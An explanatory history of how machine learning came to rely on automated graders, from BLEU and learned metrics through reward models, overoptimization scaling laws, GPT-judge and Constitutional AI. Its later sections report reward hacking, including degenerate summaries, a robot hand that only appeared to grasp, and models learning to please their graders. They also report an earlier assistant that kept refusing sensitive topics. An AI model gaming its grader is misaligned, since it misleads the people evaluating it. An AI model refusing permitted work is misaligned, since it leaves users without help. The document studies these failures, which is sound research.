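# How the machine learning field came to treat AI graders as ground truth

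## Ground truth, human labels and the precedent of BLEU

An AI grader, also called an LLM judge, is a language model that researchers use to score, compare or label text, most often text that another model wrote. Graders now do much of this work, which people used to do, under the name "LLM-as-a-judge". Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, a short history of how researchers test text-generating programs, complains that many researchers use such graders without checking that they work for the purpose at hand. Before these models existed, machine translation researchers faced the question of when a program can replace a human reader. They faced it from 2002, when they adopted a scoring formula called BLEU, and many of the current arguments about AI graders were in print by 2009.

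Translations have no answer key like that of a multiple-choice exam, because a competent translator could render the same sentence in many ways. The same is true of summaries, essays and chat replies. Researchers therefore turned to annotation, in which people label or score texts under written instructions, and used the results as the key. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) describes a typical case, the 2005 translation evaluation run by NIST, the US standards agency. Two judges scored every sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency, where 5 meant "flawless English", and again for adequacy, meaning how much of a professional translation's content it preserved.

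Human labels are slow, costly and uneven. Reiter and Belz (2009), in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, report that one trial of computer-written letters to smokers cost £75,000 and took 20 months. Asking people to rate texts is much cheaper than measuring whether smokers quit, but raters differ. In one of Reiter and Belz's experiments, one expert's ratings averaged 4.17 out of 5, while the experts as a group averaged 3.06. More recently, Reiter has raised the concern that crowd workers, who are paid per small task online, may use a language model to do the rating.

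A grader can take over three jobs from these people. It can score systems, so a paper can report which of two models writes better. It can label data that other researchers train or test on. Or it can supply the reward in training, where an algorithm adjusts a model to produce whatever the grader scores highly. When a grader supplies the reward, its errors get built into the model, whereas an error in scoring systems misleads the readers of one paper.

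### When a grader serves as ground truth

In machine learning, ground truth means the labels or scores that a study uses to check everything else but does not check themselves. The term describes how the labels are used. Human labels have usually filled this role, but they can be wrong. An AI grader serves as ground truth in a study if no human rating, measured outcome or other check could have changed the reported result, even if the paper calls the grader a proxy and acknowledges its flaws under "limitations".

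At WMT, a yearly machine translation contest, human evaluators can overrule the automatic grader. In August 2025 its organisers published *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, a ranking based entirely on automatic scores, and announced that a human evaluation would replace it. If a participating team had cited that ranking in a paper as its final evidence, the paper would have treated the automatic scores as ground truth.

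Validation means comparing a grader's verdicts with human verdicts. Some studies do this on their own task and texts. Others cite someone else's comparison, often made on different texts and with a different question to the raters, and some offer none. Cited comparisons are the hardest to judge, and Reiter and Belz use a case from psychology to warn against them. The original version of one well-known intelligence test was validated entirely on data from people of European descent. Some American school systems used a variant to decide which children should go to special education classes, and research in the 1970s showed that its scores matched teachers' assessments for children of European descent but not for other children.

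### Agreement, kappa and correlation

The simplest measure of validation is agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It flatters raters whenever one verdict is common. Suppose two raters mark answers pass or fail, agree on 85% of them, and each pass 80%. If they had marked at random while keeping those pass rates, both would pass an item 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so chance alone would give 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa subtracts that and divides by the room that was left:

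κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

A grader that passed every answer without reading it would still agree with either rater 80% of the time. Its kappa would be 0.

For scores on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's r compares the scores themselves, while Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients compare only their order. Squaring r gives R², the share of variation in one set that a straight-line fit to the other explains. A constant difference between the two sets doesn't affect correlation, so a grader that marks every essay exactly two points higher than people do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. A grader's averages over a thousand sentences per system can also correlate strongly with human averages even when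 its scores for single sentences are close to useless.

There is no set threshold for a good enough correlation. Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, borrowed thresholds from medicine, where researchers often measure a surrogate such as the amount of HIV in the blood because waiting to see who survives takes years. A correlation of 0.85 or above counts as high, and one from 0.70 to 0.85 counts as medium. The German institute that developed these thresholds essentially disregards surrogates with correlations below 0.70.

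### How BLEU scores a translation

Researchers in natural language generation were slow to adopt formal testing. By Reiter's count, none of the 25 papers at the field's main conference in 1990 contained a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis; researchers argued from linguistics or engineering instead. By 2000 they were trying many kinds of evaluation, including human ratings, automatic scores and tests of whether a text helped somebody do a task, but no technique was standard. In 2002, Kishore Papineni and three colleagues proposed BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy") as a quick substitute for human judges of machine translation.

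BLEU needs one or more reference translations by people. It counts how many of the machine's word sequences also occur in a reference, for sequences of one, two, three and four words, called n-grams. A worked example in Callison-Burch and colleagues starts with a clumsy machine translation that opens "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and then breaks down on the way to Miami. Counting punctuation marks as words, it has 18 words, of which 15 appear in four human references. Of its 17 two-word sequences 10 match, of its 16 three-word sequences 5 match, and of its 15 four-word sequences 3 match. That gives precisions of 0.83, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.20. The formula combines them as

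BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ ln p₁ + w₂ ln p₂ + w₃ ln p₃ + w₄ ln p₄)

where the p's are the precisions and each weight w is normally a quarter, which makes the second factor a geometric mean. BP is a brevity penalty. Without it a system could score well by printing only the few words it was sure of. BP equals 1 when the output is longer than the reference text, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), with r the length of the references and c the length of the output. One of the four references here also has 18 words, so nothing is lost, and the sentence scores about 0.42 out of 1. In practice researchers compute the score over a whole test set, since the formula was never meant for single sentences.

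ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin and Eduard Hovy introduced for summaries a year later, reverses BLEU's count. Its basic version measures the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the machine's text, so a summary that leaves out most of the reference scores badly without a separate penalty.

The case for BLEU rested on its correlation with human judgment. According to Callison-Burch and colleagues, its inventors showed that the score ranked five Chinese-to-English systems as human judges did, and that it could tell human translations from machine ones. Five is the smallest number of points at which a Spearman correlation can reach statistical significance, which is why Reiter excluded studies with fewer from his review. The inventors also found, as Reiter and Belz point out, that BLEU scores correlated more closely with the ratings of judges who knew only English than with those of bilingual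 judges, who could check a translation against its source. Papineni (2002) nonetheless presented the method at a conference that year as "cheap, fast, and good".

### From understudy to requirement

BLEU was quick and inexpensive, which helped it become widely used. According to Reiter's chronology, by 2010 reviewers expected BLEU in a translation paper and ROUGE in a summarisation paper, and human evaluation had become unusual at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main venues. Reiter and Belz had noted in 2009 that translation articles in the journal *Computational Linguistics* normally relied on automatic scores alone. Researchers in text generation kept using human judges for longer, but they too moved towards automatic evaluation. *Human or Machine* (2020) reports that at their own conference, the share of papers with only automatic evaluation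 rose from 12% in 2014 to 30% in 2019, while the share with only human evaluation fell from 32% to 11%.

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) covers the 769 translation papers from the ACL conferences of 2010 to 2020 that compared at least two systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them. In 74.3%, there was no other metric and no human evaluation, and for 2019 and 2020 that figure was 82.1%. Those papers had no other evidence that could overrule BLEU, so it served as their ground truth, although no one had argued that it should.

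Researchers also kept using BLEU when better metrics were available. Marie and colleagues counted 108 new metrics from the same period, each with evidence that it matched human judgment more closely than BLEU, and 89% of them never appeared in an ACL translation paper other than the one that proposed them. They suspect that researchers wanted numbers comparable with earlier papers. Reviewers also encouraged the use of BLEU, and one wrote of being "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported a rival metric and no BLEU.

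BLEU scores were less comparable across papers than they seemed. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers copied competitors' scores from earlier publications, but BLEU depends on how a researcher splits text into words and treats capitals. Marie and colleagues raised the score of one Japanese-to-English system's output from 25.5 to 27.8 by changing only such settings. In the 2020 contest, that system trailed the leader by only 1.1 BLEU points. It ranked first with the human judges and on chrF, a metric that compares sequences of characters.

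### The objections, and the case for cheap scores

Callison-Burch and colleagues objected to BLEU early, first by analysing its formula and then by showing two failures in practice. BLEU accounts for word order only through matching n-grams. A translation can therefore be cut wherever a pair of neighbouring words doesn't match a reference, and the pieces can be shuffled without lowering the score. The 18-word sentence about the plane has at least 40,320 such orderings, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken". Words that match nothing can also be replaced with any others, such as "black" and "helicopters". Synonyms earn no credit unless a reference contains them. A system in the 2005 evaluation wrote that an Iranian minister "will not attend" a conference and got no credit for those words because the reference had "would boycott".

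That system ranked first with the human judges in 2005 but sixth by BLEU. Across the seven Arabic-to-English entries, R² between BLEU and human adequacy ratings was 0.14; without this one entry it was 0.87. A defender of BLEU could easily dismiss the result because the entry was not pure machine translation. English speakers who knew no Arabic had chosen among machine-made phrases and edited the result. A second test therefore compared Systran, a fully automatic program that worked from hand-written rules, with two statistical systems. One of these was deliberately given so little training data that its BLEU score was only just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and Systran's human ratings were far higher than its BLEU score would predict.

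Three systems are too few to prove a general rule, but the pattern suggests that BLEU favoured the kind of system developed alongside it. Most of the other 2005 entries were statistical systems whose builders had tuned them to maximise BLEU, a procedure called minimum error rate training. BLEU therefore supplied the reward in training as well as the score in evaluation. Research that failed to raise BLEU looked like a dead end. Callison-Burch and colleagues said that work on syntax and on words with several meanings deserved a second look with human judges.

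Reiter and Belz found a different weakness when they tested BLEU and ROUGE outside translation. They asked 14 experienced readers of offshore weather forecasts to rate texts from six computer generators and from human forecasters, once for clarity and once for accuracy. They then scored the same texts against references written by three meteorologists, using two variants each of BLEU and ROUGE and a simple count of edits. None of the five metrics correlated significantly with accuracy. Over all seven sources the coefficients were negative, from −0.12 to −0.38, and the program that readers found most accurate ranked fifth by BLEU. The metrics correlated better with clarity, with a coefficient of 0.70 for the best one, but these readers cared more about accuracy. In an earlier trial, when one forecast was easier to read and the other more accurate, they preferred the accurate one overall in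 55% of cases and the readable one in 18%. The study is small, with seven data points, and Reiter and Belz concede that none of their correlations, including the favourable ones, would be significant under a strict statistical test.

In 2018 Reiter systematically reviewed 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgment from 34 papers. Most were medium or high for whole translation systems, but they were poor for single texts, and for text generation they were poor at every level. He was more concerned by how much the correlations varied. At WMT, the correlation for English to German was −0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013, even though both years used news texts and the same general kind of human ranking. The 2013 result therefore gave researchers little reason to expect a similar correlation on a new task. None of the studies had tested BLEU against the experience of real users.

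In BLEU's defense, automatic scores made possible research that human judges could not have supported, as Callison-Burch and colleagues grant. Nobody can hire a panel to rate each small change a developer tries in an afternoon, still less each of the many settings that a tuning procedure runs through. Once the references exist, scoring another system costs almost nothing, which matters to a group without money for raters, and anyone can repeat the calculation. I found no critic who disputes this. The critics object when researchers go beyond using BLEU to choose which ideas to pursue and cite it in papers as proof that an idea worked. Reiter's evidence supports the first use in translation but not the second.

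### Metrics that learn from ratings

Some researchers trained automatic metrics on human ratings. In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) started from BERT, a Google language model, and added a final layer that predicts a rating for a sentence and its reference. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and human ratings. Because they had few human ratings (5,360 for the 2017 test), they first made 6.5 million practice pairs by altering Wikipedia sentences, for example by deleting words or translating them into another language and back. The model learned to predict several signals for each pair, including BLEU and ROUGE, before it was trained on human ratings. On the 2017 WMT data, its scores for single sentences had an average correlation of 0.82 with human ratings, compared with 0.48 for BLEU.

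Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, gave their model the source sentence as well as the reference, so that it might catch errors of meaning that a comparison with one reference would miss. They trained versions on different kinds of human judgment, including overall scores and detailed records of errors. Later versions of COMET can work without a reference. Much of the training data comes from WMT. According to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024), WMT annotators scored sentences from 0 to 100 starting in 2017, and the organisers later moved to methods in which people mark errors.

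These metrics have a better claim than BLEU to stand in for people, but they can fail in a new way when the text they score differs from their training data. Sellam and colleagues warn that, as systems improve, a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may be unable to separate the best systems of 2019. Changes in subject matter can also cause problems. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested translation metrics on chemistry texts, a field not covered in their training, and found agreement with people of 0.78 to 0.83, compared with 0.96 between the people themselves.

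The translation field tries to catch such failures through WMT, which has run since 2005, according to *Evaluating Evaluation* (Koehn, 2007). Besides its contest for translation systems, WMT holds one for metrics, in which organisers collect fresh human judgments and rank each metric by how well it reproduces them. The contest tests metrics again each year on new systems. Language models now enter too, and *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports that large models did well at ranking whole systems, while older metrics that use a reference beat them on individual segments. Few other fields that use AI graders have a similar annual test, and even in translation it did not end the use of BLEU. *xCOMET* (2023) describes BLEU and its relatives as still very popular, and researchers were still reporting BLEU in 2025.

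Even at WMT, automatic scores can gain more authority than the organisers give them. The 2025 preliminary ranking came with a warning that it might favour systems that generate several translations and use an automatic score to choose one, since they select for something close to what the ranking measures. Human evaluation corrects this only for the systems that reach it. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would evaluate every system in the 2026 contest, without automatic metrics first being used to decide which systems they see.

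## Reward models trained to stand in for human raters

Researchers trained metrics such as BLEURT on human ratings to score finished translations. Reward models also learn from human judgments, but researchers use their scores to train another model. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI, at first with colleagues from DeepMind, developed this method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for games and then for text. In the work on text, people still judged the final results. In 2022, an OpenAI team replaced those judges with a reward model to measure how misleading such models' scores can be.

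### Too many verdicts for people to give

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, gets a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to make high-reward actions more likely. It needs a great many rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used Atari games and simulated robots, ruled out having people supply every reward because such systems can need thousands of hours of experience. Training on text also requires too many rewards for people to supply them all. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used two million episodes to train each model, and each episode produced a passage that needed a score, but there were never more than 60,000 human labels. At a minute per passage, one rater would need about 33,000 hours to score a single run.

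Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips of a program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and fitted a model to their choices of the better clip. Each choice took three to five seconds. The model then supplied the rewards used in training. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did, yet 700 comparisons were enough for simulated robots to come close to robots trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers also trained a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no scoring formula, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

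Most of these tasks had a built-in score, which the researchers hid from the program and used to check the results. They found that training could fail if they collected all the comparisons at the start. On Pong, some programs learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on indefinitely. Because the comparisons covered only early play, the reward model captured only part of the real goal. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the program changes.

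### The pairwise loss

The contractors compared clips because people found it easier to be consistent about which of two was better than about a score for each. The reward model has to turn those choices into scores. For text, it takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y preferred) − r(x, y rejected))

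Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the model gives the preferred summary 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller would choose the first, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the predicted chance would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

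The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. It also assumes a single scale of quality. If labellers split 60 to 40 over a pair of summaries, the best-fitting difference in scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whether the minority were careless or had a different idea of a good summary.

### What the first labellers rewarded

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, with labellers supplied by the company Scale AI. Labellers chose the best of four texts, and the loss compared the chosen text's score with the scores of all four. For simple matters of style, 5,000 labels were enough to improve the model substantially. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful text and 86% of the time when it was vivid description. The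 researchers also trained a model to score well on a sentiment classifier built from Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the model trained on human labels in 77% of cases, so the ready-made classifier was a poor substitute for human labels on the task itself.

Summaries went less well. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on Reddit and 84% to 16% on news. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, two authors agreed 61% of the time, but an author and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time, where chance would give 25%. The reward model had fitted its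 labels, but those labels did not measure what the researchers wanted, and testing against more labels from the same people could not have revealed this.

To stop the language model from drifting into nonsense that happened to score well, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the text, ρ is the probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a summary 20 times as likely and β is 0.05, the penalty is about 0.15. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from where it started. In one run a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The instructions told labellers to reject sexually explicit text,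 so the model learned to write nothing else, in fluent English, while the researchers slept.

### The 2020 summarisation study

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues put much more work into the labels for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a paper with several of the same authors. They trained labellers, paid them by the hour, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers defined a good summary by their own judgment and hired labellers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. The reward model therefore stood in for labellers who were themselves standing in for the researchers.

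On a subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Over the whole training set, labellers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. Each comparison offered two choices, so guessing would give 50%. Much of the disagreement probably arose because choosing between two decent summaries is often a matter of taste.

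Stiennon and colleagues then measured how often their larger, 6.7-billion-parameter reward model chose the same summary as a labeller. In each test, one model wrote both summaries. The "imitation" models below were trained only to reproduce human-written summaries.

| Source of the summaries | Reward model and labeller | Two labellers | ROUGE and labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small imitation model, Reddit | 70.8% | 68.6% | 57.7% |
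| Large imitation model, Reddit | 69.7% | 70.8% | 56.9% |
| Large model trained on the reward, Reddit | 62.3% | 60.4% | 49.9% |
| Large imitation model, news | 66.5% | 66.9% | 55.2% |

The reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did, even on news articles, which it had not been trained on. Its agreement with labellers fell to 62% on summaries from the model trained against it, but agreement between labellers fell too, probably because the summaries had become harder to tell apart. ROUGE predicted labellers' choices on those summaries no better than chance.

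These averages hid some systematic errors. When labellers improved a summary by making it longer, the reward model scored the new version higher 89% of the time, as often as other people preferred it. When they improved it by making it shorter, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher less than two thirds of the time. In about 42% of cases in another test, the reward model scored a post's title higher when it was written twice than when it was written once.

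Training on the reward still produced better summaries. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times its size. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the reward, the figure was about 65% after a correction for length. People made these comparisons, so the reward model was not the study's ground truth. Their labels took thousands of hours of work.

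### Optimising too hard

A reward model can agree with people on ordinary summaries but misjudge strange ones, and training a summariser to maximise its scores can produce those strange summaries. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training a series of summarisers against an earlier reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties, which allowed more optimisation. They then asked labellers to compare the results with human-written references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

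The final summarisers in the study had KL divergences of 14 and 18. A summariser with a divergence of 250 summarised a post about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a plea for help. It used almost the same template for other posts, including ones about gymnastics and a roommate. The summaries still roughly conveyed the subject of each post, which may be why they scored well.

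Stiennon and colleagues generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest score. When they scored summaries with the ROUGE formula, human approval peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they used a reward model. The reward model was the better grader, but optimising hard enough against either one eventually lowered human approval.

### A reward model in place of the humans

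Measuring this decline precisely would take a huge number of human labels, because the differences are small and each curve needs many points. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train models to follow instructions from human feedback. They defined its scores as the truth and called it the "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

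They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence for best-of-n has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and the gold score set to zero at the start, the curves were:

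Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α governs the initial gain, and β governs how quickly further optimisation erodes it. (This β is unrelated to the penalty strength above.) The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would rise to 1 at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4, and fall back to zero at d = 4, where the divergence is 16. The proxy score would keep rising, so a researcher who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

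Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, but they tested one of them, the best-of-n curve, on new data. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held when they extended the experiment to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they tolerated more optimisation. More labels also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons proxies of every size did little better than chance. The effect of dataset size followed no clean formula, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out. In this set-up, a KL penalty did no more for the gold score than stopping training early.

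Random error in the proxy would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's, but it can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then also selects for positive noise, so only a share Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Fresh labels should reduce this problem, as they did in Pong. Under their formula, splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, each with a newly trained proxy, would add βd log k to the final gold score, provided the coefficients stay constant.

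The gold model was ground truth by the definition used here, because no human rating could have changed the curves. Gao and colleagues said so openly, and the choice was reasonable for their question. They wanted to know how a proxy reward model's scores diverge from the gold model's as optimization against the proxy increases, and any sufficiently complex source of labels can serve as the gold standard for that. The general shape of their curves also matches what Stiennon and colleagues had found with human raters.

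The numbers are harder to apply to human raters. The gold model was always consistent, whereas labellers in the 2020 study disagreed with each other more than a quarter of the time. The gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3, so they may miss the same flaws that a person would notice, in which case the experiment understates the damage. The experiment also leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention an example of this gap, a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. They left a comparison with human labels to future work. They also warned that the curves might not hold for models able to manipulate a proxy deliberately, which they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do. That assumption is less safe for current models, which can learn to please their graders.

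Direct alignment algorithms skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts instead of the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well. Unlike the gold model, GPT-4 did not produce the training labels. It stood in for human opinion, and the results depend on how well it did so. In other methods, such as Constitutional AI, a model also produces the preference labels.

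### GPT-judge and the TruthfulQA benchmark

Researchers were meanwhile training models on human verdicts to score benchmarks. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?" An answer counted as truthful if it stated nothing false, so "I don't know" passed. They judged the answers themselves for all their main results. They also had an outside researcher choose between a true and a false reference answer for 100 of the questions, and the researcher disagreed with them on 7.

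Because judging answers by hand was slow, Lin and colleagues also trained a substitute, GPT-judge. They fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to label answers true or false, using about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 model answers that they had judged by hand. On answers from models left out of its training, GPT-judge matched the human verdict 90% to 96% of the time. The 90% figure was for UnifiedQA, a model family with a different design whose answers looked quite unlike GPT-3's. Lin and colleagues had validated their grader on the study's own task, which is stronger validation than many later users of AI graders have offered.

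GPT-judge also agreed with 89.5% of the verdicts on a human participant's answers, which Lin and colleagues took as a sign of robustness. But 94% of those answers were true, so marking every answer true would have given higher agreement. The best model they tested was truthful on only 58% of the questions. As models improved, their answers would come to resemble the participant's, so anyone who used GPT-judge alone to score a much newer model was relying on the 2021 validation where its evidence was weakest.

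Lin and colleagues had recommended GPT-judge as "quick and reproducible", but it ran on OpenAI's servers. By February 2024 OpenAI had shut down the underlying model, and other researchers had to train replacements on Llama 2, whose weights anyone can download. TruthfulQA also had a multiple-choice form that needs no judge, and Stanford AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC* preserves the multiple-choice results of 150 models from the first Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* later introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question. The two answers were matched in length and format where possible, so that models could not use superficial cues to pick the right one.

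Developers continued to fine-tune judges after GPT-judge. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe language models as widely used both to evaluate answers and to supply rewards in training, two uses that OpenAI's researchers had kept separate in 2020. They say that developers often prefer fine-tuning a smaller judge to prompting a leading general model, because the smaller judge performs better for its size and is less prone to common biases. They also ask how well a judge trained on answers from today's models will evaluate answers from future ones.

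## Constitutional AI and preference labels produced by a model

OpenAI's summarisers learned from a reward model trained on people's choices. In December 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a method in which a language model makes some of those choices. They trained a chat assistant to be harmless without asking anyone to label harmful answers. Instead, they wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply it. Training of this kind became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

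### Critique and revision

Bai and colleagues started with an assistant they had trained only to be helpful, using human labels. They gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, a practice called red teaming. Crowd workers had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model wrote another 140,335. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then told the assistant to point out what was harmful in its own answer, then rewrite it without the harmful parts. The new version advises against hacking because it invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They ran this cycle four times for each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time.

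The critiques were often inaccurate. In a series about stealing from a grocery store, the fourth critique was that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although the user never mentioned a child. Even so, the first rewrite removed most of the harmful content in nearly every case. Large models rewrote answers almost as well without critiques, but the researchers kept them because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. They then fine-tuned a fresh language model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

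### How a probability becomes a label

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each red-team prompt. Another model, the feedback model, received the conversation, one principle and the two answers, marked A and B. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Another mentions Martin Luther King Jr. and Gandhi.

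The researchers didn't just record which letter the feedback model chose. They took the probabilities it gave to A and B and rescaled them to add up to 1. If it gave A a probability of 0.30 and B 0.10, the label became 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. This is called a soft label. With p as the label for A, and Δ as the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the training loss is

loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

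When p is 1, this is the loss that OpenAI used for human choices, and it keeps pushing the two scores apart. When p is 0.75, the loss is lowest at Δ = log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. A soft label therefore indicates how close the choice was, which a single human vote does not. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones in Bai and colleagues' experiments. They suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 75% chance of being better were better about 75% of the time.

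The researchers also had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. It then assigned almost every choice a probability near 0% or 100%, and the assistant trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. They fixed this by limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%, which kept the score difference implied by any label to at most 0.41.

The reward model learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons supplied by the feedback model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons supplied by crowd workers. People also wrote the principles and worked examples in the prompts and judged the finished assistants. The method therefore trained without human labels only for harmlessness, although it is often described as using none at all.

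### Why Anthropic wanted fewer human labels

Bai and colleagues' most ambitious reason for using AI feedback was what they called scaling supervision. They argued that AI systems already outperformed people at some tasks and would probably outperform them at more, so people would need other AI systems to help check the work. They said this would work only if the supervising model improved along with the model it supervised and stayed aligned with what people intend. Their experiments could not test whether either condition would hold for much stronger models.

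Their other reasons were more immediate. A list of 16 principles is short enough for anyone to read, while tens of thousands of preference labels are too many for a person to read and summarize. A developer who wants different behaviour can edit a principle instead of paying for new labels. The researchers also hoped to spare people the "rather unsavory work" of provoking a model into harmful answers, although this study still relied on prompts from people who had done that work.

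Anthropic's researchers also wanted to correct a mistake caused by human labels. Their previous assistant often refused to discuss sensitive subjects, and could keep refusing for the rest of a conversation. It had learned to refuse because crowd workers preferred refusals when they compared answers to harmful prompts.

### Testing the feedback model and the assistant

Before using a model's labels, Bai and colleagues tested whether models could recognise the better of two answers. They used 438 comparisons in which Anthropic's researchers had written the conversations and chosen the better answer. Models already scored well over 90% on the 221 older comparisons, so the researchers added 217 harder ones, including cases where a harmless and helpful answer should beat an evasive one. Accuracy rose with model size, and step-by-step reasoning helped the larger models considerably. The largest,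 with 52 billion parameters, came close to a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the researchers expected still larger models to match it. The test validated the models on the study's own task, though the standard was the judgment of the company's own staff.

Crowd workers tested the finished assistants by talking with them and choosing between two models' answers at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, the assistants trained on AI feedback were judged less harmful than those trained entirely on human labels. Because people made these final judgments, the feedback model was not the study's ground truth.

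However, the comparison gave the new method an advantage. Bai and colleagues told the crowd workers in this test to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the workers whose labels had trained the older kind of assistant had no such instruction and had rewarded evasion. The result shows that written principles let Anthropic change its goal quickly, but not that a model labels harm better than people given the same goal.

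Training for too long also caused problems, as one would expect from Gao and colleagues' curves. The assistant became harsh with users or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy and accusatory answers, and thought this improved the assistant's behaviour.

### Google's comparison of AI and human labels

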